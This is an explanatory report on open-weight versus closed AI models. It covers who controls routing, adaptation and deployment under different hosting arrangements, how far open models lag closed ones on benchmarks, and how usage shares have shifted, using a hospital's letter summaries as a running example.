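# Open-weight models and institutional control over AI routing, adaptation and deployment

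## What changes when an institution can download a model's weights?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model's weights stay on computers run by its developer or by a cloud company the developer has approved, so customers can only send it requests and read its responses. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on closed models. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, OpenAI and Amazon have released open-weight models, ranging from some that fit on a phone to others that need racks of servers. For a company, university, hospital or government, the choice between open-weight and closed models largely determines who can switch the model off, read the text sent to it and retrain it.

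A model's weights are the numbers used in its calculations. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes them as learned parameters that "overlay the model architecture", which is the fixed plan for those calculations. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). That is about four and a half bits per parameter. Developers can get the number of bits this low through quantization, which saves memory by storing each parameter less precisely but may reduce quality.

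Inference means running a trained model to produce output. A hospital, for example, might use a model to summarise each specialist's letter about a patient in five lines for the family doctor. Software splits the letter into tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. The model uses its weights and those tokens to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the summary is complete. Inference doesn't change the weights, so the model learns nothing from the letter. Hosts, the organisations whose computers run models, usually charge by the token, with different prices for input and output.

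Developers tend to release models in families of related sizes or versions. OpenAI's gpt-oss family includes one model with about 120 billion parameters and another with about 20 billion. The smaller one needs less memory and costs less to run, and a hospital may find it good enough for letters.

Researchers shared large models before companies regularly did. The community project BLOOM published its weights, data and code in July 2022. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) starts its timeline of key open-weight models with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI, whose main products are closed, released gpt-oss that August. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 as a service on its own computers. Three days later it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its capacity, as *China's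 open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, which let other companies run K3 on their own machines (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). Amazon, which sells access to Claude and GPT through its cloud, released Ergo on 1 December 2026. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and is the first open-weight model that Amazon developed itself, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

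### Open weights and open source

People often call all of these models "open source", but most do not meet OSI's Open Source AI Definition. The definition requires a developer to release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. An open-weight release need only include the parameters and enough code to run them.

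The definition does not oblige developers to publish every training document. In the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the stated reason is medicine, among other fields, where the law may let a developer train on records but not pass them on. The developer must then describe the records closely enough for a hospital to assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients. Even with that allowance, few prominent models qualify. For Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), analysts looked at sixteen notable open releases, and none shipped the data recipe that OSI's definition asks for. (Mozilla prints OSI's ten-point definition for software beside this finding. Those ten points contain no data requirement; it comes from the separate definition for AI.)

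The models that meet the standard are mostly research projects. When OSI's volunteers tested the definition on real systems, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. Lambert places models on a spectrum and gives Nvidia's Nemotron as the main example of one in between, since Nvidia publishes a good part of the training data but withholds the rest. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that half of the ten most-used models in an earlier Mozilla count had an OSI-approved licence. However, a permissive licence on the weights is not enough to meet the standard, because it provides neither the data nor the training code.

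How much the undisclosed training data matters depends on what the institution wants to do. The hospital can run an open-weight model, keep it for years and fine-tune it (train it further on a small set of its own examples) without knowing what the developer trained it on. But it cannot find out whether the training data held many letters like its own, or trace a recurring fault in the summaries to its origin. Open Source Initiative staff call open weights insufficient for healthcare, which seems too strong for a task where a doctor can compare each summary with the letter. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) more usefully argue that weights are enough for comparing a model with others and for testing it, which is most of what the hospital needs, but only sometimes enough for explaining its inner workings.

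### One letter, four arrangements

The simplest way for the hospital to start is to buy access to a closed model from its developer. The hospital's software sends each letter to the developer's computers and gets a summary back. Michaelov and colleagues describe a closed model as a hidden procedure, which can include a system prompt (instructions that the provider places ahead of the customer's text), output filters, web search and sometimes several models. The hospital cannot tell which part caused a bad summary.

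The hospital also cannot stop the service from changing. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on recognising prime numbers, in which scores changed by as much as 60% when OpenAI replaced the March 2023 versions with the June ones. OpenAI has since retired both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the test on them. Although the example is old and recognising prime numbers is very different from working with cardiology letters, the hospital has the same problem. If its doctors check five hundred summaries in spring, the result holds only for the version they checked. Some developers offer dated versions, which help for as long as the developer keeps them running.

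The hospital could instead reach a closed model through a cloud company, perhaps one that already stores its records. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells models from many developers through its Bedrock service. AWS usually copies the developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither the letters nor the summaries. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became exceptions in June 2026. To use either model on Bedrock, customers had to accept a setting that sent prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days with human review, as reported in InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). The hospital could have protected its letters by setting retention to zero, but Bedrock would then have blocked its requests to any model that requires retention, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

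Retention rules can also differ between open and closed models from the same developer. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps flagged traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days but exempts the open-weight gpt-oss models.

A cloud contract does not stop the developer from withdrawing the model. AWS's model card, *Claude Fable 5*, gives a launch date of 9 June 2026 and an end of life "no sooner than" 9 June 2027. But on 12 June AWS cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users in all regions. Anthropic had requested this to comply with a US export-control directive, according to the AWS notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that service resumed on 1 July. A hospital that had moved its letter summaries to Fable 5 on launch day would have had them for three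 days and then gone nearly three weeks without them, unless it switched to another model. Switching would have been fairly easy because Anthropic's other models on Bedrock kept working, but the hospital would have had to check the summaries again.

With an open-weight model, the hospital can choose the model and the host separately. The host may even be the same cloud company. AWS, for example, added 18 open-weight models to Bedrock in December 2025 (Ticong, *AWS Adds 18 Open-Weight Models to Supercharge Bedrock's AI Stack*, 2025). The letters still leave the building, and the host can still read them, raise its price or drop the model. But the hospital can move its work to another company that runs the same weights, if the licence allows it. Results can differ between hosts, even with the same weights. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its price for output between 2.3 and 4.6 times, which Mozilla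 records as the first rise in list price for an open model. Customers could pay the higher price or change models, as they could with a closed model, but they could also look for a cheaper host.

Finally, the hospital can self-host the model by downloading the weights and running them on computers it owns or controls. The letters then stay within its own systems, and the version its doctors checked in spring is still the one running in autumn. Michaelov and colleagues advise users to record where and when they downloaded a model and to store a copy, because the developer can update or remove the public one. They also recommend recording the hardware and software versions, which can affect the output even when the weights stay the same. The download is usually free, but the hospital has to pay to run the model (Fortune, 2026). It also takes over work that it may not have noticed a provider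 doing. If a summary contains a drug dose that wasn't in the letter, no outside company's filter checks the summary before it reaches the family doctor.

Who holds each power varies with the arrangement:

| Who can… | Closed model from its developer | Closed model through a cloud company | Open-weight model at a third-party host | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| withdraw the model | Developer | Developer or cloud company | Host, from its own service only | Institution |
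| change the model | Developer | Developer; the cloud company can change how it runs | Host | Institution |
| set the price | Developer | Developer and cloud company, by their contract | Host | Nobody, per token; the institution pays for machines, power and staff |
| see the prompts | Developer | Cloud company, and the developer where its terms require it | Host | Institution |
| filter outputs | Developer, then institution | Developer and cloud company, then institution | Host, then institution | Institution |
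| retrain the model | Developer; the institution only through a service that the developer sells | Developer; the institution only through a service that the developer allows | Institution, if the host agrees to run the result | Institution |

An institution that self-hosts on rented machines sits between the last two columns, since the owner of the machines can still cut it off.

### Three decisions in one purchase

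When the hospital buys only a hosted service, it accepts three decisions as a package. Routing determines which model answers a given request. Adaptation determines how that model behaves, through instructions, filters and further training. Deployment determines on whose computers and in which country the model runs.

The supplier of a closed service makes much of each decision about routing, adaptation and deployment, sometimes visibly. When Fable 5 launched on Bedrock, AWS explained that requests judged harmful would go to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. The customer did not write that routing rule. A letter about a patient's overdose or infection might conceivably trigger such a rule, and a different model would then write the summary. The supplier also adapts the model with a hidden system prompt and limits deployment by selling the model only in certain regions.

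Once the hospital has the weights, it can make the decisions separately. It might send routine letters to a small open-weight model and long cancer histories to a large closed one. It might fine-tune the small model on a few thousand summaries that its doctors have corrected, then run it on its own servers or pay a host to run it.

Only some of this control depends on open weights. A hospital can route letters among closed models from several developers without downloading anything. Some developers also sell fine-tuning of closed models, although the retrained model stays on their computers or their partners'. The hospital needs the weights to run a model on any machine it chooses and to keep the retrained model. Open weights also give it more models to route letters to, including a copy of its own that no supplier can shut down.

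The decisions also constrain one another. If the hospital's rules forbid sending letters outside the building, its router can choose only among models that fit on the hospital's machines. The choice of model can also favour a particular host. Customers can download Ergo and run it on their own hardware, as Millward notes in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (2026), but Amazon tuned it for Amazon's chips, and the advertised speed of more than 400 tokens per second is for Bedrock. A hospital that runs Ergo on other chips would have to measure the speed itself.

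## How capable are open-weight models at each size, and how far behind are they?

In late 2026, institutions can download models with anywhere from about one billion parameters, small enough for a phone, to nearly three trillion. In between, Google's Gemma 4 31B, released in April 2026, can run on one powerful graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI calculation.

The strongest Chinese models are Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. US developers have released several models since October: Reflection AI's Beam, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, and then Nvidia's Nemotron 4 Super and Amazon's Ergo on the same day (Lambert, 2026, *Podcast #21*). Europe has Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, and smaller models from public research projects, such as the Swiss Apertus and the EU-funded EuroLLM.

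The table gives the sizes of some models, including a few older ones that institutions still use. Ergo's figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), and the rest come from *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a German benchmark for public administration.

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Meta (US) | 1.2 billion | all |
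| Qwen3 4B | Alibaba (China) | 4 billion | all |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft (US) | 14.7 billion | all |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI (US) | 21 billion | 3.6 billion |
| EuroLLM 22B | UTTER (EU) | 22.6 billion | all |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss AI (Switzerland) | 70.6 billion | all |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | 117 billion | 5.1 billion |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral (France) | 675 billion | 41 billion |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion |

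The last column shows active parameters, the ones used to process a single token. This number is lower than the total for mixture-of-experts models, in which part of each layer consists of many parallel blocks of weights called experts. For each token, a small calculation scores the experts, and only the few with the highest scores process the token. The model then combines their outputs. The next token may go through different experts.

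Gpt-oss-120b is larger than Apertus 70B, but it does only about a fourteenth as much arithmetic per token because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its experts for each token. Such a model can generate text nearly as fast as a much smaller one. However, any token might need any expert, so all of them must be kept in memory, and gpt-oss-120b needs more memory than Apertus if both store their weights at the same precision.

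Mozilla estimated in September 2026 how much capability an institution gives up by using smaller machines. It used the Intelligence Index, a single score that the company Artificial Analysis calculates from its tests of AI models. The best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below. The ten-point drop is about the same as the gap between the best closed and best open models in June, when yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, recorded 60 points for Claude Fable 5 and 51 for GLM-5.2 on nearly the same version of the index.

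The capability loss is larger for models that run on a single GPU, but it shrinks with time. In August 2025, Somala and Emberson found that models small enough for a consumer GPU matched the best models of any size within a year, according to *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research institute Epoch AI.

### How long ago was a closed model this good?

Analysts usually measure the gap between open and closed models in time. For each open model, Raschka counts the days from when the public could first use a closed model that scored at least as high to when the open model's weights were released. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. Ergo scores 323, which Fable 5 had reached 175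 days before Ergo's release. Among earlier models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind.

The lag grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open model. By 3 December 2026 it was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Ergo, although neither model had changed. The lag also doesn't show how far closed models have advanced in the meantime. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

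Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had reported a lag of three months and 7 points. It averages the lag over several months, which smooths out the jump at each release. Individual scores are much less certain than one might infer from the averages. Epoch AI's intervals for Kimi K2.6 (148 to 159) and GPT-5.5 (155 to 166) overlap.

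Mozilla estimated a similar lag, 4.4 months, from different data. The research organisation METR measures how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model fails half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's results and found that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so it grows by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, in 4.4 months. If the best closed model completes twelve-hour tasks half the time, the best open one should do the same for tasks of about seven hours. Mozilla adds that "under eight hours either model does the job", which is too strong, since the open model would still fail about half of its seven-hour tasks.

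These three estimates rely heavily on public tests or on a few models. Anyone can download the questions in a public test, so developers may train on them, by accident or on purpose, and raise the score without making the model better at other tasks. *How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares nine public tests with eight wholly or partly private ones. It divides each test's scale into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model passing a step and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several steps in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Recent open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

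Training on test questions is only one possible reason for the difference. People who run private tests often use outside hosts that promise not to keep the questions, and a host's faulty set-up can lower an open model's score. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar pattern after downloading a model and running it on its own cloud servers. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of translating programs into another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 60.7% and GPT-5.5 78.0%. These results don't prove that Z.ai trained on the GPQA questions, because PortBench is also harder and the leading models' GPQA scores are too close to the maximum to differ much.

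CAISI rated GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about level overall with GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In April, it had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI). An institution's own documents are more like a private test than a public one, so for much of 2026 a lag of six to ten months was probably more realistic than three or four.

Whether the gap between open and closed models is closing depends on which delay analysts measure. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. They find that with each new era, open models take half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model. Both findings can be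 true because closed models keep improving while open models catch up with that first model.

### The gap on particular tasks

The results Amazon (2026) published with Ergo show how much the gap varies by task. Briefcase-AA scores are Elo ratings, which are based on comparing models in pairs. The other scores run from 0 to 100.

| Test | Run by | Ergo (open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) | Opus 4.8 (older closed) |
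|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE, held-out software tasks | Amazon | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 80.8 | 40.8 |
| DeepSWE, public software tasks | Amazon | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 60.1 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Amazon | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 67.9 | 9.0 |
| GDPval-AA 1.0, professional work | Amazon | 86.2 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 87.5 | 86.5 |
| Briefcase-AA, professional work | Independent leaderboard | 1615 | 1672 | 1797 | 1570 | 1321 |

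Amazon built AI SWE from tasks in its own businesses and kept their data out of training. Ergo easily beats the older closed model on it but trails Opus 5.5 by 20 points, even though it leads Opus 5.5 by 3 points on the public DeepSWE. The held-out result is probably the better guide to unfamiliar work. It may still overstate how well Ergo compares with other open models, since Amazon chose the tasks and Kimi K3.1 Pro does better than Ergo in all the other rows.

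The relative gap between open and closed models is widest on Terminal-Bench Science, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scores about half as high as GPT-6 Astra and Ergo less than a third as high. Both still score well above Opus 4.8, which was at the frontier only weeks before mid-July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Closed models improved so quickly on these tasks that an open model could be only months behind and still score far lower.

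Results for professional work are mixed. All five models score within five points of one another on GDPval-AA 1.0. On Briefcase-AA, Opus 5.5 leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 125 Elo points, so under the usual formula it would win about two comparisons in three. Both open models beat GPT-6 Astra there. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 leads the earlier Kimi K3 by 92 points on a newer version of GDPval-AA, equivalent to winning about 63% of comparisons. Mozilla calls the set of results that includes this one "mostly vendor-run".

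Open models have been weak at handling very long documents. In one kind of test, a model must find several facts hidden in a text of a million tokens. Mozilla reports scores of 89% for Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for the open DeepSeek V4 Pro, but doesn't say who ran the test. Both models date from the first half of 2026, so newer ones may score differently. The hospital's specialist letters are far shorter than a million tokens, but a search through decades of records could come closer to that length.

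Open models have also led on some tasks. Axios reported that when Kimi K3 launched in July, it ranked above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for building the visible part of websites. The company Arena bases that ranking on votes by developers who don't know which model produced which result.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open models were four to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that on AISI's 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was released 4.3 months earlier, and that the gap was somewhat longer on extended tasks. By October, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months, using GLM 5.3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models.

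### Two tests of institutional work

In spring 2026, Dalerci and colleagues at Bundesdruckerei, the German federal printing company, compared 39 mostly open-weight models on office work in German. Programming scores are a poor guide to this kind of work. The models summarised documents, answered questions about them and identified their topics. The whole benchmark used ten German datasets, including six that the researchers built. They ran most open models on up to four GPUs, usually with weights quantized to four bits, and accessed the largest through commercial services.

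Mistral Large 3 scored highest on German summaries, at 0.780. Phi-4, which has 14.7 billion parameters, tied for second with OpenAI's closed GPT-4o Mini at 0.770, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion. Each score is the average of four measures: two compare the summary's meaning with that of a reference summary, one uses another language model to check the facts, and one is the share of summaries written in German.

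Choosing a small model was still risky. Models above 70 billion parameters averaged 0.757 for summaries and those up to 20 billion averaged 0.646, with a wide spread. Google's Gemma 2 2B produced German only 42% of the time. A model with a good average could also do poorly on some texts. Mistral Small 3.1 ranked first on two summary datasets but 27th on Swiss court decisions. The hospital would have to test a small model on its own letters and check for individual errors as well as averages, because one invented drug dose matters more than a slightly clumsy summary.

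MÖVE cannot show how far open models trail the closed models of late 2026, because the OpenAI models it includes for comparison, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, date from 2024.

*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used newer closed models and a much harder task. It tested nine models on 2,005 decisions about cancer care, 1,586 from US treatment guidelines and 419 from published reports of colorectal cancer cases. A model might have to choose a treatment, ask for a missing test result or move the patient to a different part of the guideline. Every model received the same instructions. A program with fixed rules marked the answers, and oncologists who checked a sample agreed with 93% of its verdicts.

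On the guideline questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 37.2% fully correct. GPT-5.5 scored 30.2%, statistically indistinguishable from four models that the researchers label open-weight, which scored between 31.5% and 32.5%. One of the four, Qwen 3.6-Plus, is available only as a hosted service according to Epoch AI, but the comparison still holds for the other three. Running the whole test cost $20.68 with Sonnet 4.6 and $3.73 with GLM-5.1, the best open model. GLM-5.1 also came first on the case reports under strict marking, although answers were marked against what the treating doctors had done, which was often unusual.

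Zhang and colleagues also counted how often a model committed to a treatment too early or when it should have asked for information. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on about 21% of guideline questions, and the other seven models on 4% to 8%. The researchers say open-weight models have a more predictable safety profile, but the seven models with lower rates include two closed ones, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so openness doesn't explain the difference. All nine models got the same 42.1% of the full question set wrong, and a hospital should not let any of them make these decisions alone.

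### When the lag matters

All the lags above start when a closed model becomes publicly available, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose a developer finishes a model in March and releases it in June, and an open model matches it in September. The public lag is three months, but the developer has had that capability for six months and may have a better model by then.

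CAISI's tests include Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, the best publicly available model in the comparison at 40.7% and Mythos Preview at 57.2%. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed Mythos Preview by nearly twice as much as it trailed the best public model. A government assessing what AI developers can do needs to allow for this wider gap, but a hospital choosing a model for its letters doesn't, because it can't buy Mythos Preview.

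The hospital may not need to worry about the public lag either. If its doctors were satisfied with a closed model's summaries a year ago, an open model that now matches it is good enough, however much closed models have improved since. Users sometimes prefer the weaker model. A programmer commenting on *How far behind are open models* has access to Opus 4.6 but sometimes chooses Qwen3.6 27B because it automates boring work but still requires close supervision, which helps the programmer keep understanding the code.

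The lag is a bigger problem for work that only the newest models can do. On Amazon's own Ultra Long Horizon test, Opus 5.5 scores 60.1%, Ergo scores 20.5% and Opus 4.8 scores 5.7%. For an institution that wants AI agents to complete such long tasks unsupervised, Ergo would be a great improvement on the closed models of early summer, but it would still fail about four times out of five.

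## How much work has moved to open-weight models?

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models processed 78% of the tokens that passed through OpenRouter in the week of 23 November 2026, up from 31% in the first week of December 2025. OpenRouter is a gateway, a single access point through which developers can use models from dozens of companies. Because every request passes through the gateway, OpenRouter can count which models its customers use.

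Two other gateway operators publish similar counts. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, put the open-weight share at 11% of tokens in April 2026 and 29% in June, in Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — July 2026* (2026). The share reached 36% in July, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and 56% in August, according to Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*. By mid-October it had passed 70%, as heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported. (Vercel warns that it may revise earlier months, which could be why Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, gives 13% for April.)

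Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing company data, charts the share of tokens going to open-weight and closed models at thousands of enterprises that use its Unity Gateway. Its count excludes requests that customers send through the gateway to outside providers.

Other measurements count people or companies. In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. These three groups add up to 100%, so the percentages cover only developers who already use some model. Fortune (2026) reports on purchases by customers of Ramp, which provides payment cards to businesses. Among customers that spend money on AI, the share paying for platforms that run open-weight models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July.

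| Source | Sample | Unit | Earlier open-weight share | Latest open-weight share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | Applications and agents on its gateway | Tokens | 11% (April 2026) | 56% (August 2026), over 70% (reported in October) |
| Vercel | The same | Spending at list prices | Under 4% (June 2026) | 14% (August 2026) |
| Vercel | Enterprise customers | Customers with an open model in production | – | About 1 in 8 (June 2026) |
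| OpenRouter | 209 billion requests, December 2025 to November 2026 | Tokens | 31% (December 2025) | 78% (November 2026) |
| OpenRouter | The same | Spending | – | Just over a quarter (2026) |
| Mozilla | Developers who use AI models | Developers | – | 79% (2026) |
| Fortune, from Ramp | Ramp customers that buy AI | Companies paying a model-serving platform | 4.5% (January 2026) | 6.1% (July 2026) |

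OpenRouter and Vercel both recorded a very quick rise in the open-weight share of tokens on their platforms in 2026. Both mainly serve developers who build applications and agents, and a hospital or a ministry probably sends a smaller share of its tokens to open-weight models than those developers do.

### Why the shares differ

Suppose the hospital uses an open-weight model to summarise 20,000 letters a month, at 3,000 tokens each. It also sends 1,000 long cancer histories to a closed model, at 40,000 tokens each. The open model costs $0.50 per million tokens and the closed one $4. (The prices are invented, and they ignore the difference between input and output.)

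| | Open-weight model | Closed model | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 20,000 | 1,000 | 95% |
| Tokens | 60 million | 40 million | 60% |
| Spending | $30 | $160 | 16% |

A count of companies would include the hospital once as a user of open models and once as a user of closed ones, regardless of how much it used each.

Vercel's August figures resemble the last two rows of the example, with open models at 56% of tokens and 14% of spending. Each percentage point of open-weight tokens accounted for 0.25 points of spending (14/56), and each point of closed tokens for 1.95 (86/44). Closed tokens therefore cost about 7.8 times as much on average, as Vaughan-Nichols also calculates. The same calculation gives a ratio of about ten for June and six for July, when customers took up Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Those two models cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's,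 according to Vercel, and they account for nearly all of July's rise in open-weight spending.

Vercel estimates this spending by pricing each request at the developer's published list price, so the index overstates what a company pays if it has negotiated a discount with Anthropic.

Part of the difference in price comes from the kind of work customers send to each model, but shares of tokens and spending also differ within a single kind of work. In coding, the largest use on Vercel's gateway, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens in July, while Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending.

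Agents make tokens an especially poor measure of work. An agent carries out a task in many steps, and at each step it usually resends the model its earlier instructions, files and results. A page that the agent reads once and resends thirty times adds thirty-one pages of tokens to the count. On OpenRouter in October, the average request from an agent carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. Agents made 21% of requests in November but accounted for 79% of tokens and 54% of spending.

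Much of that rereading is cheap because hosts can cache text, storing the calculations for a passage so that the model doesn't have to repeat them. A fresh input token on OpenRouter costs nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token 28 times as much. A customer who moves a long-running agent to an open-weight model can therefore shift many tokens but relatively little of their spending.

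### How much of the growth was new work?

Use of closed models can grow even as open-weight models gain share. On Vercel's gateway, the closed share of tokens fell from 71% in June to 64% in July, but total volume grew by 59%. For every 100 tokens that customers used in June, 71 went to closed models. In July they used 159, and about 102 went to closed models, an increase of about 43%.

OpenRouter's weekly volume rose from 5.4 trillion tokens in early December 2025 to 250 trillion in late November 2026. Based on the open-weight share at each date, weekly use of closed models grew about fifteenfold, from 3.7 to 55 trillion tokens, while use of open-weight models grew more than a hundredfold, from 1.7 to 195 trillion. Most of the work open-weight models now do on OpenRouter was therefore not on the platform a year earlier.

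Some work did move, though. Google's share of tokens on Vercel fell from 24.0% in June to 10.7% in July, and its token volume fell by nearly 30%. Most of the share it lost went to DeepSeek. Among customers that used over 10 million tokens in each month, Vercel found that about 60% had changed at least a quarter of their mix of models between June and July. Not all of those changes favoured open models, since OpenAI's cheapest model, GPT-5-Nano, accounted for 85% of the volume that OpenAI added.

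### What gateway data leave out

Companies that contract directly with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google usually have no reason to use OpenRouter. Tunguz (2026) points out that OpenRouter's rankings are biased because they exclude this traffic. They also exclude use of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as consumer apps. Nearly all of this missing use is of closed models, so gateway figures overstate the open-weight share of total AI use.

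Gateway data also misses self-hosted models, which on its own would make it understate the open-weight share. When the hospital runs an open-weight model on its own servers, no gateway operator sees the tokens. None of the measurements above shows how large this traffic is. It would have to be enormous to offset the direct contracts and consumer apps that gateways also miss, and Fortune reports that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominate how American businesses buy AI.

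Gateway customers are also unusually ready to switch. They chose a product built to offer many models, and on Vercel's gateway they can change models with one line of code. A hospital can't respond to a price cut that quickly if its software supplier has built one closed model into its records system. According to Vaughan-Nichols, Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, wrote in August that adoption by large companies was still early.

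Ramp's 6.1% is probably too low as a measure of open-weight use because it is based on payments to specialist model-serving platforms. A company that uses an open-weight model through Amazon's Bedrock pays Amazon instead, and one that hosts the model itself pays for machines and electricity.

### Using open weights without downloading them

Very little of the traffic in these figures shows institutions running models themselves. This is clearest in Vercel's token and spending shares, for which it counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, four developers that serve their own models through the gateway. A customer who sends a request to DeepSeek this way is renting from the developer, much as an Anthropic customer does, but can later take the same model elsewhere.

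Vercel calls this way of counting conservative because it leaves out open-weight models that other companies host, such as gpt-oss and Google's Gemma. Counting by developer can also overcount, since it would include Kimi K3's tokens from 16 July, eleven days before Moonshot published the weights. Vercel counts by model instead, whoever hosts it, when it measures the share of enterprise customers with an open model in production.

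The other datasets also mostly describe rented models. Databricks computes its open-weight share from models it hosts. On OpenRouter, several hosts often compete to run the same model, and the number of hosts grew from 78 to 131 over the year. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely described companies cutting their AI costs in May by trying cheaper open models at such hosts.

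Digital Realty, which runs data centres, built an internal chat system on open-weight models and sends some company data only to models it hosts on its own private machines, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese account of *Financial Times* reporting. Scott Wallace, a director at the company, gives data sovereignty and security as the reasons.

### AT&T, Tinder and the gap in production

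AT&T, the American telecommunications company, had bought models from Anthropic and OpenAI for customer service, call transcription and coding. *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (Tan, 2026) reports that open models made up 20% of AT&T's AI use by May 2026 and 40% by September. AT&T aims for 70% within a year and processes about 45 billion tokens a day, according to 机器之心. Its chief data officer, Andy Markus, says that cost matters a great deal at that volume, and that the company moves a task to an open model when that model is cheaper and about as accurate. AT&T also fine-tunes open models on its own data for some tasks.

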